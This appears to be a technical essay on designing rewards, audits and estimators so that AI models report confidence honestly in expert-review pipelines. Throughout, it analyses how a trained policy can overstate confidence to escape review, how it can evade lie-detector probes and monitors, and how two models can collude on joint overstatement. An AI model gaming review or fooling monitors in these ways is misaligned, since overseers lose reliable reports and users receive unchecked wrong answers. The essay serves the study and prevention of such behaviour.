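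Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program, not the model, chose the report with the highest expected payoff. When a Brier score was the only penalty offsetting the benefit of selection, the program moved reports furthest from the initial estimates for the agents whose estimates were best. The DeepSeek agents had an average Brier penalty of 0.138 before reporting, compared with more than 0.5 for the Qwen agents, but the program moved the DeepSeek agents' reports by 0.668 on average and the Qwen agents' by about 0.2. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in character between the models, because the size of the move depends on how far each estimate is from the cutoff. The simulations do show that good calibration before the incentive applies does not prevent it from distorting reports.

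Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good selection either, because with a fixed number of places, only the order of the reports matters. When the agents discussed and revised their estimates, the average Brier penalty fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the documents chosen also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364 on a standard ranking measure.

### Why the pivot charge helps near the cutoff

When the program calculated payoffs exactly, compensation with a Brier score already produced perfect reports, so the pivot charge could not improve them. The charge helped when the calculation was slightly wrong. With random errors of about 0.05 in the payoffs, reports changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensation alone and 11.2% under the full scheme.

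Under a Brier score, reporting confidence at the cutoff when true confidence is x below it lowers the expected reward by x². The pivot charge adds a loss proportional to x, which is much larger than x² when x is small. This charge is another of Schervish's bets, placed at the cutoff. Giving the Brier score more weight can have a similar effect, but in these simulations it took a weight of about 8 to do as well as the pivot charge. With sparse audits, that weight multiplies the variance of the Brier part of the reward by 64.

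An error in the assumed stake had a larger effect. When the deduction exactly equaled the benefit of selection, both schemes always produced the selection that honest reports would produce. When Zhou and colleagues made the true benefit 5% larger or smaller than the deduction, the full scheme did so in 46.5% of cases and compensation alone in about 15%. Zhou and colleagues also prove that any uncancelled benefit makes some overstatement near the cutoff worthwhile under either scheme.

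In the running example, if the trainer only deducts the stake and leaves 0.0005 of it, the policy overstates its confidence when its honest confidence p is between 0.778 and 0.8. If the policy also earns the break-even payoffs for review, so that letting a doubtful answer stand loses 0.8 − p on average, the range shrinks to between 0.7995 and 0.8, or about 1 answer in 900 instead of 45 in 900. But the trainer then has to know the expert's accuracy as well as the stake, and misjudging that accuracy by 0.01 in either direction creates a new range, about 0.01 wide, in which the policy misreports its confidence.

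### How few audits can deter a false report

The threat of an audit can also deter false reports. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers a home exam where students report their own scores and the examiner can retest some students. Honest students must never get less than they deserve. The examiner also can't rely on enormous penalties, because no grade may fall below −ξ.

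Their rule has a floor grade γ. Anyone who claims γ or less gets γ and is never checked. The examiner checks a higher claim r with probability

(r − γ)/(r + ξ),

and gives −ξ to anyone whose retest doesn't match. A liar then expects exactly γ whatever she claims, which is no more than honesty would earn her. With γ = 0.6, the examiner checks a claim of 0.9 a third of the time if the lowest grade is 0, and 6% of the time if it is −4. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their conditions can improve on this one in both the number of checks and the inflation of grades. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, checking 20% of students keeps the average inflation below 5% of the grade, even with no grades below zero.

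Higher claims are checked more often because they earn higher grades. In a review pipeline with a fixed stake, every report above the threshold gains the same 0.01, so the audit rate could be constant. If an audit could prove a report false, auditing 1% of unreviewed answers with a penalty of 1 would be enough.

An audit of a single answer can't prove that. An honest report of 0.9 goes with a wrong answer one time in ten, so any penalty for errors will sometimes hit honest reports. Meir and colleagues treat this as noisy verification and ask only that honest reporters do well enough on average. In their simplest scheme, the examiner checks a report r with probability r. An unchecked report earns r + 1/4, and a checked one earns 2y − 3/4, where y is the result. The expected reward is

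1/4 + p² − (r − p)²,

which is RLCR's expected reward plus a constant. This works without weights but takes far too many checks, about 260 of the 300 answers that honestly skip review. They can multiply every audit probability by a factor θ, but the largest penalty then grows to 1/θ² − 1/4, or about 400 at θ = 0.05. They don't claim that this construction is the best possible. Auditing a constant 5% of answers and weighting RLCR's reward by 20 keeps the largest penalty at 20.

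Removing the incentive to escape review takes much less than that. The trainer can leave the bonus of 0.01 in place and charge a fine F for each error that an audit finds among the unreviewed answers. At a 5% audit rate, the stake becomes

D = 0.01 − 0.05 · (1 − p) · F.

With F = 1, this is zero at p = 0.8, −0.005 at 0.7 and +0.005 at 0.9. The policy gains nothing by overstating its confidence in doubtful answers or by sending good ones to the expert. An answer honestly reported at 0.9 has a 0.5% chance of a fine and still earns half the bonus on average. The audit rate times the fine has to equal 0.05, so if fines can't exceed 0.25, the trainer must audit at least 20% of unreviewed answers. That 0.05 depends on the stake, so this deterrent also fails if the trainer has the stake wrong. It affects only whether an answer goes to the expert, and accurate reports above the threshold still require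 a proper score on the audited drafts.

### Deterrence without payments

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies organisations that can't charge money, such as food banks. In each round, a planner gives a resource to whoever reports the greatest need for it. She can audit the winner afterwards but can't take the resource back, so her only punishment is to ignore a liar in all later rounds. A lie gains at most 1 unit of benefit, so an agent should be honest whenever the audit rate times its expected future benefit is at least 1. For example, a 1% audit rate deters anyone who expects at least 100 units of future benefit.

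With a fixed audit rate q, K agents and T rounds, the total benefit lost to misreporting is at most K(K − 1)/q, and the planner makes qT audits on average. For 3 agents, 10,000 rounds and a 5% rate, the loss is at most 120 and the average number of audits is 500. A fixed rate wastes audits early on, when agents have a lot to lose, and is too weak near the end. Dai and colleagues therefore raise the rate as an agent has less left to lose. The loss is then at most K², or 9 in this example, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of T. The planner has to use reports that may be false to estimate how often each agent would win under honest reporting, so the scheme lets agents flag estimates they think are biased. Its guarantee covers only one equilibrium, while the fixed-rate bound holds for all of them.

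Standard training on single answers has no later rounds in which the policy could lose the bonus. A trainer could create some by grouping 50 questions into one episode and withdrawing the bonus for the rest of the episode after a false report. With a 5% audit rate, this deters overstatement as long as the policy still expects at least 20 more bonuses. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the report was false here either. If the trainer withdrew the bonus after any audited error, a policy that honestly reported 0.9 confidence on all 50 answers would have a 22% chance of losing it at some point.

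An artificial currency or promises of better treatment later can also take the place of money. Dai and colleagues note that the existing versions of both require the planner to know in advance how the agents' needs are distributed.

### Charges as terms in the reward

A trainer has less need for such substitutes because a reward term can replace a payment. The trainer adds the penalty to the reward, in the same units as the stake. This requires no money, and the policy can't opt out, a possibility that takes up much of Boutilier's analysis.

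The terms must still cancel after the training software processes them. Suppose the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.4 and includes a bonus of 0.01 for escaping review, which a deduction of 0.01 is meant to cancel, and half the responses escape. If the software standardises the task reward and the deduction separately, the difference between escaping and not escaping becomes 0.025 for the bonus and 2 for the deduction. The deduction is then 80 times too large, and training pushes reports down instead of up. Combining the task reward and the deduction before standardising avoids this.

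A reward term cannot cancel a stake that is outside the reward. For example, a developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that sends the fewest answers to review is also selecting for overstated confidence. The guarantees of Zhou and colleagues do not cover such benefits, which the platform neither controls nor measures.

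## Taking the confidence estimate away from the model that answers

The repairs so far adjust the reward of a policy that still states its own confidence. A developer can instead have a separate estimator produce the confidence estimate and train it only to be accurate. The policy then has no number to overstate or understate. But its answers still affect the estimate, so if review affects the policy's reward, that can still change what it writes.

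### How far apart the two can be

| Arrangement | What the review stake can still change | What the estimate can't draw on |
|---|---|---|
| One model, separate rewards for answer and confidence | all the shared weights, through the answer | nothing |
| Separate output head or probe on the policy's internal states | the states themselves, but not the head or probe | whatever the head fails to extract |
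| Frozen copy of the original model, given the question and answer | only the answer text | how the policy reached the answer, and what it has learned since |
| Different model, given the question and answer | only the answer text | the policy's reasoning and internal states |
| Score based on the question alone | nothing | everything about this answer |

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input. Like a separate output head, it protects fewer parameters than it seems to. In *Narrow Decision Models*, for example, heads turn an encoder's final states into probabilities. The heads and other added parts have 6.4 million parameters, while the trained body of the encoder has 110 million. Training that body with a review bonus could change the states the heads depend on without changing the heads themselves.

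*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites Gupta and Jenner's finding that models can learn to evade monitors on their internal states when training directly rewards a lower monitor score. It also cites a 2026 result that a strong enough penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this evasion.

The policy writes the answer, a frozen copy of the original model processes the question and answer, and a probe on the copy's internal states estimates confidence in the answer. Training the policy can then affect the estimate only through the answer's text.

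### Separate rewards inside one model

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps one model but splits its reward. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The text before the marker gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The text after the marker gets a reward for accurate confidence. Neither reward affects the other part of the response.

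They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Same method without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The correctness-only model reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, so separate rewards preserved accuracy more than they improved it. The pattern was similar for a larger Qwen model and a Llama model. On the first LiveCodeBench programming test, accuracy was 31.4% with separate rewards, 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with rewards for correctness alone.

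Ma and colleagues attribute the drawback of joint training to a conflict between raising accuracy and reducing calibration error. In an overconfident model, answers with higher confidence are more often right, so making confident answers rarer also makes right answers rarer. However, their proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to reduce the calibration error. Raising accuracy also narrows an overconfident model's gap between confidence and accuracy, and if the error is the square of that gap, including this effect removes the conflict. The comparison of results with and without separation is better evidence than the proof.

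The confidence reward also distorts the model's reports. It is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the answer's own result (1 or 0) and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. Reporting the median target maximizes the expected reward. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones, the median target is about 0.81, so every attempt would avoid expert review at a threshold of 0.8. Squaring the gap would remove this distortion, but the best report would still lie roughly halfway between the answer's own chance of being right and the model's average accuracy on the question.

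None of these experiments included a reward for escaping review. If a developer added one to the answer's reward, it would not be applied to the confidence words, but the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence words. The answer also comes first, so the policy could learn to write answers that make high confidence more likely to follow. The calibration reward would counteract this, provided the trainer graded those answers.

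### Answers that the estimator overrates

Suppose the estimator is entirely separate from the policy, the model that writes the answers. The trainer grades every draft and gives a reward of 1 if it is right, and the policy also gets an unintended 0.01 whenever an answer avoids review. For some question, the policy could write either of two drafts, each with a 0.5 chance of being right. The estimator gives the first a confidence of 0.50, which sends it to review, and the second 0.82, which does not. The average reward is 0.50 for the first draft and 0.51 for the second, so training favours the draft that the estimator overrates.

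An outside estimator is worse than a self-report in one respect, because the policy isn't penalized when the estimate is too high. A policy that reported its own confidence as 0.8 instead of 0.5 would add 0.09 to its expected Brier penalty, far more than the 0.01 it gained by avoiding review. That penalty kept overstated answers within 0.1 of the threshold. With an outside estimator, an answer with only a 0.5 chance of being right can escape review if some wording gets it a high enough estimate. To avoid review, the policy would even accept a draft that was up to 0.01 less likely to be right. The pipeline loses much more, because the expert would have raised the chance of a right answer from 0.50 to 0.95 at a cost of 0.15.

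This can happen even with an unbiased estimator. Suppose its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the policy produces 32 drafts that each have a 0.6 chance of being right, the highest estimate will be about 0.81 on average. Picking the draft with the highest estimate exploits these random errors immediately, whereas training can exploit only errors that follow a pattern, such as inflated estimates for long or emphatic answers.

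The trainer can restore the penalty by subtracting the estimator's squared error from the policy's reward. If e is the estimate and y is the result, the reward becomes y − (e − y)², which is RLCR with the estimator's number in place of the policy's. Among equally accurate drafts, escaping review then benefits the policy only when 0.01 exceeds (0.8 − p)², the same condition as for a self-report. But this reward also penalises good answers that the estimator underrates. A draft with a 0.90 chance of being right and an estimate of 0.50 gets an average reward of 0.65, while one with a 0.85 chance and an accurate estimate gets 0.72.

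### Training against a lie detector

The closest experiments concern deception. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a probe to recognise responses that contradict the facts a model was given. During labelling, responses that the probe flagged went to a simulated expert who preferred the truth, and the rest went to a simulated cheap labeller who preferred lies. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. These labels trained a reward model, which then trained the policy. The probe always used the original model's states, so the policy could affect the probe only through the text it wrote.

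The trained policy's responses were deceptive 8% of the time with a probe that caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time with one that caught 57%. With the weaker probe, nearly all the deceptive responses scored below the cutoff. Many still scored well above truthful responses, so a lower cutoff would have caught them but raised more false alarms. A training method that learns from fixed pairs of responses, rather than from the model's own attempts, produced only 15% deceptive responses with a probe that caught 82% of lies. This fits the idea that a policy tries many responses and so finds ones that an estimator misjudges. Cundy and Gleave note that even a good probe doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since an undetected lie still gets the highest reward.

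Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for the largest, partly because the larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. Their reward models were, if anything, better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies.

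A frozen probe can also flag too many truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on text from other models and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own responses. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones, which in a review pipeline would fill the expert's queue with good answers. Training the probe on the model's own responses largely avoided the problem, which suggests that an estimator needs new examples as the policy's style changes.

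These experiments used a much larger stake than 0.01, which probably made evasion more likely. But the probes separated lies from truthful responses with an AUROC above 0.98 when the training and test data matched. No confidence estimate described so far consistently comes close, so a policy trained against one could learn to produce more answers that the estimate overrates.

### Disagreement among repeated samples

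A pipeline can sample several answers to each question and send the question to expert review if the answers differ, without using a confidence number. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement between answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

A policy can still gain by giving the same answer every time. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, each with a 0.5 chance of being right. If the policy picks at random, five samples all agree only 6% of the time, so 94% of such questions go to the expert. If it always picks the same answer, it is still right half the time, but none of these questions go to review. Any positive stake favours this consistency, and no scoring rule penalises it because the policy never states a probability.

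A model's sampled answers can become less varied even when sending an answer to review doesn't affect the reward. Ma and colleagues prove that a policy rewarded only for correctness can reach the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single right response. Any mixture of right responses gets the same reward, so the policy can collapse this way but doesn't have to. In their training run, the model's average confidence on competition mathematics, calculated from the probabilities of the words it wrote, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The trained model still got more than half of those problems wrong, so it must have been confident in some wrong answers.

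When Cundy and Gleave almost removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, every response followed the same template.

A disagreement trigger depends on how often the trained model repeats the same wrong final answer, which neither measurement counts. The effect could be large. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one otherwise, five samples disagree 91% of the time. If training raises the wrong answer's share to 95%, they disagree only 23% of the time. Sampling from a frozen copy would preserve the variety of answers, but it would also send the expert questions that the trained model has since learned to answer.

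### An outside score against models that decide for themselves

Kiyani and colleagues compared an outside score with models that chose for themselves when to seek help. They used four tasks:

- diagnosing a patient, with further history and test results as help
- answering questions about a table, with database queries as help
- planning household chores, with object locations from the resident as help
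- solving competition mathematics, with hints from a stronger model as help.

The next table shows how the models did on their own. The first number is how often the model sought help. The second is the missed-support rate, the share of cases where help would have improved the answer but the model didn't seek it.

| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 23% / 71% | 47% / 53% | 54% / 28% |
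| Tables | 76% / 11% | 46% / 43% | 30% / 63% |
| Chores | 42% / 58% | 63% / 34% | 49% / 46% |
| Mathematics | 28% / 71% | 65% / 14% | 53% / 37% |

On diagnosis, Gemini sought help on 47% of cases and missed 53% of those where help would have been useful, the same share it would have missed by choosing at random. Qwen did no better than chance on chores and mathematics. Gemini sought help on 65% of mathematics problems, although help improved its answer on only 4%.

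The outside score estimates how likely help is to improve the answer. If the score is above a cutoff, the system gets help. Otherwise it still gets help with a small fixed probability, usually 5–20%. Each time it gets help, the system compares the answers with and without it and adjusts the cutoff and the score. The random requests are weighted like random audits and serve the same purpose.

Kiyani and colleagues set the system's target to the missed-support rate that each model had reached alone, then compared how often the system and the model sought help. With scores learned from a numerical summary of the question, the system sought help less often than the model alone in all 12 combinations of task and model. With scores that applied a learned correction to the model's stated confidence, it did so in 11. Uncorrected stated confidence was unreliable, and on tables it made Qwen seek help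 far more often than when Qwen decided alone.

The outside score had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on feedback about when help had worked, and the models were not. A model trained on the same feedback might do as well. The missed-support rate also does not measure the harm that help can do. Help on diagnosis corrected 10.6% of Qwen's answers, but overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so help must have changed about 11% of them from right to wrong.

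Kiyani and colleagues prove that the missed-support rate stays close to its target without assuming anything about how the agent's answers are distributed. If a policy learned to write answers that hid its need for help, the random requests should reveal the missed cases and the cutoff should fall, leading to more requests. But the guarantee is loose. With random requests at 10% and typical settings, it allows the rate to exceed the target by six percentage points even after 100,000 cases where help would have been useful. The experiments didn't train the models, so they don't show how well the score would work on a policy that gains by avoiding help.

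### What only the policy knows

The main argument against separation is that the policy may have information about an answer that isn't in the text. It may have derived one date from several facts and guessed another, then written both in the same way. An estimator with only the text would give both dates the same score, which is no more useful for review than the policy that always reported 0.86.

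One result from Ma and colleagues seems to support this. They trained a small separate network to predict accuracy from the probabilities of the policy's words. Its AUROC averaged 0.575 over the five mathematics tests, compared with 0.749 for the probability of the response and 0.753 for an RLCR model's stated confidence. They attribute the low score to training, which they say distorts the policy's internal states, but the network never received those states. Its training labels were also average accuracies for each question, so it had no examples of how right and wrong attempts at the same question differ. A better-trained estimator might have scored much closer to the other two methods.

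Kiyani and colleagues tested directly which information mattered, using Gemini on diagnosis. With a score based on the question, the system needed about as much help as with one that also used the answer or the reasoning. With a score based on the answer alone, it needed noticeably more. If this held generally, a developer could base review on the question alone, and the policy's answers would not affect the decision to review. However, every score in this test also started from the model's stated confidence, which may have carried some of the missing information. A score based only on the question also can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same question, which could matter more on long mathematical problems.

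A developer can keep some of the information in the policy's stated confidence by using it as one input to an outside estimator. In Kiyani and colleagues' tests, this worked better than ignoring the stated confidence when it was informative, as with Gemini on mathematics. It worked worse than ignoring it when it was misleading, as with Gemini on tables, because the estimator first had to learn to correct for it. If the policy is rewarded for avoiding review, its reports can become misleading during training, and the developer has to keep updating the estimator to correct for them.

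The choice therefore depends mostly on how well the trainer knows the stake. If the reward terms cancel the stake, the policy's own report is the better source, since it can use everything the policy knows. If the stake is unknown, an outside estimator is safer, provided the trainer keeps retraining it on the policy's latest answers. Retraining requires grades for answers that skipped review, so using a separate estimator doesn't save the expert any audits.

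## Whether honest reporting can be an equilibrium

Most of the calculations so far hold the review rule fixed and determine which report earns the policy the most. In practice, the developer who sets the rule (the overseer) will change it after seeing the reports drift, and the policy will then adapt to the new rule. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if neither side gains by changing, which means that honesty must be the policy's best reply to the rule and the rule must be the overseer's best reply to honest reports.

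With a fixed stake of 0.01 for escaping review and a Brier penalty of weight 1, honesty is not an equilibrium. If reports are honest, the overseer's best threshold is 0.8, but at that threshold the policy overstates every true chance between 0.7 and 0.8. With the break-even payoffs, where a reviewed answer earns 0.80, honesty is an equilibrium. It can still fail if the overseer moves the threshold, for example because of a backlog, and forgets to change the review charge, a problem that Boutilier's deduction avoids.

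### Correct routes from overstated reports

The overseer can get the answers she wants reviewed even if some confidence reports are dishonest. Suppose the stake is still 0.01 and she wants the expert to review every answer whose true chance p of being correct is below 0.8. If she sets the threshold at 0.9, overstating confidence in an answer below it is worthwhile only when 0.01 exceeds (0.9 − p)², which means when p is above 0.8, so answers below 0.8 still go to the expert.

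| True chance p | Net gain from reporting 0.9 | Best report | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | −0.0224 | 0.72 | expert |
| 0.79 | −0.0021 | 0.79 | expert |
| 0.81 | +0.0019 | 0.90 | stands |
| 0.85 | +0.0075 | 0.90 | stands |
| 0.95 | none needed | 0.95 | stands |

Every answer goes where the overseer wanted, although the policy overstates its confidence in all answers whose true chance of being correct is between 0.8 and 0.9. The same method works when the policy benefits from review. With a stake of −0.01 and a threshold of 0.7, the policy understates its confidence in answers whose true chance is between 0.7 and 0.8, so they go to the expert as intended.

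The threshold has to shift by the square root of the ratio of the stake to the penalty weight, but it cannot usefully go above 1 because no report can exceed 1. At a stake of 0.04, the threshold is already 1. At 0.09, even a threshold of 1 lets through every answer with a true chance above 0.7. Of the 900 evenly spread answers from the earlier examples, 500 then have a stated confidence of 1, and 200 of those should have gone to the expert. Raising the penalty weight to 2.25 brings the ratio back to 0.04 and restores the correct routing. A heavier penalty is therefore useful here, even though no finite weight removes the overstatement.

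Lovén and colleagues prove more generally that a sharp threshold achieves the best possible routing if the ratio of stake to weight is at most (1 − c)², where c is the cutoff the overseer wants. The threshold is set at c plus the square root of that ratio. They compare this threshold to the reserve price in an auction, which a seller sets above her own valuation because she expects strategic bids. They also show that no approval rule that rises linearly can do as well. Under such a rule, the policy inflates every report by the same amount, except near the ends of the scale. The chance of approval therefore still rises gradually with the true chance that the answer is correct, but the overseer wants it to jump from 0 to 1 at the cutoff.

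The theorem assumes that every answer has the same stake. If some answers had a stake of 0.01 and others 0.0025, a threshold of 0.9 would let the first kind skip review at an actual confidence of 0.8 and the second at 0.85, so no single threshold would suit both. The theorem also holds the answer fixed, whereas a real policy might clear the higher threshold by giving a vaguer answer. Finally, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 is right only for a policy that has learned to overstate its confidence. With an honest policy, it would send 200 good answers to the expert unnecessarily. The resulting loss would equal that from ten wrong answers, as would the loss from leaving the threshold at 0.8 for a policy that overstates.

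### Retuning the threshold

The theorem also assumes that the overseer commits to her rule before the policy reports. Suppose instead that she starts with a threshold of 0.8, audits the answers at each stated confidence, and adjusts the threshold. Answers with overstated confidence cluster at exactly 0.8, and she wants the answers at 0.8 reviewed if fewer than 80% of them are right.

| Threshold | True chances in the cluster | Share of the cluster that is right | Best response to the cluster | Answers on the wrong route |
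|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 75% | review it | 200 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 80% | either | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 85% | let it stand | 0 |

When the threshold is 0.8, the audits show that the cluster is worth reviewing, so she raises the threshold just above it. The policy then raises its reports above the new threshold, and she raises it again. This stops at 0.85, where reviewing the cluster no longer gains anything, but 100 doubtful answers still skip review.

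To reach 0.9, the overseer has to commit to a rule that looks too strict. If a few honest reports of 0.85 turn up, audits will show that these answers are right 85% of the time and don't need an expert. If she lets them through, she has lowered the threshold to 0.85, and the policy will learn to use it. To keep the correct routes, she has to go on reviewing any answer stated at 0.85, even though she knows it is probably good enough.

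Lovén and colleagues also propose commitment as a way out of their trilemma, but their commitment binds the agent. The overseer fixes in advance a list of actions the agent may take alone. If the agent's best action is on the list and its chance of success meets a threshold, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent hands the task to a competent delegate. In both cases it reports its true chance of success. This keeps helpfulness and calibration at their maximum but gives up some autonomy.

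The proposal assumes that something blocks any departure from the protocol, including a false report. Lovén and colleagues say they don't claim the agent would follow the protocol willingly, and that enforcement can't rely on detecting small lies, because that takes too many observations. For a language model, nobody can look up the true chance that an answer is correct and compare it with the report, so this assumption leaves most of the original problem unsolved. Committing to a threshold is much easier, because the developer only has to leave a setting alone.

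### When recalibration recovers the information

An overseer who knows that reports are inflated can correct them if answers with different true chances of being right still get different reports. Under the S-shaped review rule from the earlier example, the policy reports about 0.812 when its true chance is 0.8 and about 0.710 when it is 0.7. The overseer can audit answers at random to learn how often those at each stated confidence are right, then convert each report back to the true chance.

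If she then bases review on the translated numbers, the policy faces a slightly different rule. Its overstatement stays about the same instead of escalating, at least for a small stake, because it depends on how steeply the rule rises, and the translation shifts the rule along the scale while hardly changing its slope. At 0.8, the policy still overstates by about 0.012, which the translation still removes.

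A hard threshold loses information that no translation can recover. At a threshold of 0.8, answers with true chances of 0.71 and 0.79 both get a report of 0.8. The overseer can learn from audits that such answers are right 75% of the time on average, but can only review all of them or none. This pooling is harmful only when the pooled answers fall on both sides of the cutoff, which they do not with the threshold of 0.9.

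If the stake is large enough, the policy can end up giving every answer the same report. Suppose the stake is 0.3 and there are 100 answers, 20 with a true chance of 0.5 of being right and 80 with a chance of 0.95. Reporting 1 instead of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected penalty, which is less than the stake, so the policy reports 1 for all of them. The overseer can't use the reports to distinguish the answers, but 86% of them are right, so she accepts them all without review. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, provided she would review any answer with a report below 1.

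Economists know this outcome from cheap talk, where sending a message does not directly affect the sender's payoff. The standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, always has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the messages. The sender then has no reason to make them informative, so she loses nothing by ignoring them. When the two sides' interests are close enough, there can also be an equilibrium in which the messages are informative.

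Lovén and colleagues point out that their setting differs from cheap talk because the report is scored against the outcome. This matters most when the overseer ignores the reports. If she reviews every answer whatever its stated confidence, a high report can't avoid review. Only the Brier penalty still depends on the report, so honesty is the single best reply. The reports are then worth using again, so ignoring them is not stable as it is under cheap talk. But this holds only where someone grades the answer. In a pipeline without audits, nobody scores a report above the threshold, so the choice between 0.8 and 1 is cheap talk.

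### Setting models against each other

Competition can remove some incentives to misreport. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, returns to decision markets, where a forecast can influence which action is chosen. For example, action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time. A lone forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule expects a score of −0.69 if the decision maker picks A and −0.56 if she picks B, because B's outcome is easier to predict. So the forecaster gains by claiming that A succeeds only 20% of the time, which makes B look like the better choice.

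Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the decision maker towards a predictable action then raises every forecaster's score equally, so the subtraction cancels the gain. If one forecaster lowers its forecast for A to 20%, a rival who honestly reports 50% scores 0.22 more on average when the decision maker picks A. If she judges each action by its most favourable forecast, she picks the best action in every equilibrium, and all forecasts about that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all forecasters and outcomes alike, only such zero-sum scores can achieve this.

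The same subtraction helps with a reviewer who leans towards the stated confidence. Suppose two models state confidences r₁ and r₂ in the same draft, and the reviewer leans towards their average with strength α. If each model receives the other's Brier penalty minus its own, the first model expects

(1 − α) · [(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²].

This is largest at r₁ = p, whatever the other model reports, and the trainer doesn't need to know α.

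Hudson's evidence comes from a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately let the model benefit from influencing the choice. Without competition, the model's forecasts became less accurate across all actions, though they stayed accurate for the chosen action. With competition, accuracy kept improving, and models that had already learned to manipulate the choice largely stopped doing so.

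The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. The group as a whole then can't gain by coordinating, because the scores always add up to zero. This changes if the models are also rewarded when an answer skips review, because both can gain at once. Suppose an answer skips review only if both models state at least 0.8, and each model then earns 0.01. For an answer with a true chance of 0.72, honesty is an equilibrium, because one model can't make the answer skip review alone. But if both report 0.8, their penalties cancel and each earns 0.01. A model that returned to 0.72 would gain 0.0064 in relative score but lose the 0.01, so the joint overstatement is also an equilibrium, and both models earn more from it than from honesty.

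Training can make collusion even easier. If one policy plays both roles and the trainer adds the two rewards, the scores cancel and only the stake remains. The scores then no longer penalize the policy for reporting 0.8 on a coin toss, so using two models is worse than using one. Hudson avoids this by training each forecast against a frozen copy of the other. Competition doesn't replace audits, because the scores still depend on the outcome.

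### Do trained models find the best reply?

Equilibrium arguments assume the policy always finds its best report. Models given the payoffs in a prompt mostly act on them, but a policy that learns from rewards may never find out that overstating confidence earns more reward if it rarely does so.

Lovén and colleagues consider other ways of improving a policy. If a developer keeps many variants and repeatedly copies the high scorers, the population converges on the best reply, provided some variants already use it. Many trainers penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model. The ideal policy then multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. For an answer with a true chance of 0.72, reporting 0.8 earns 0.0036 more reward than reporting 0.72. If β is 0.01, the odds of reporting 0.8 instead of 0.72 rise by a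 factor of only 1.4, however long training lasts. But if the trainer replaces the reference with the latest model after each round, ten rounds multiply the odds by about 37.

Training can also produce overconfidence when the policy has no stake in review. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared training algorithms on uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, using the logarithmic score as the reward. One of the algorithms, GRPO, standardises rewards within each group of responses to the same question.

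In the simplest experiment, 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers, and the model only had to pick a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. GRPO pushed the reports to 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and to 0.01 for the rest. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell.

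| Training algorithm | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward. Neither divides by the spread of rewards. Accuracy was almost the same throughout, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

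Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, explain what the division does. In large groups, training behaves as if the probability of each outcome were proportional to its true probability divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. For a right-or-wrong answer with reports clustered near r, the spread under any smooth proper score is proportional to 1 − r if the answer is right and to r if it is wrong. The policy is therefore drawn towards

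pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

When the true chance is 0.7, an honest policy is pushed towards reporting 0.84. Once its reports reach 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and the target keeps rising until the reports approach 1. The division in effect turns a proper score into the absolute-gap penalty.

Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model that searches news articles and forecasts events. They trained it with and without the division, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. With the division, both scores steadily worsened during training while accuracy stayed about the same, and the forecasts became too extreme. According to their theory, other distortions can occur when there are more than two outcomes, including forecasts that are too cautious.

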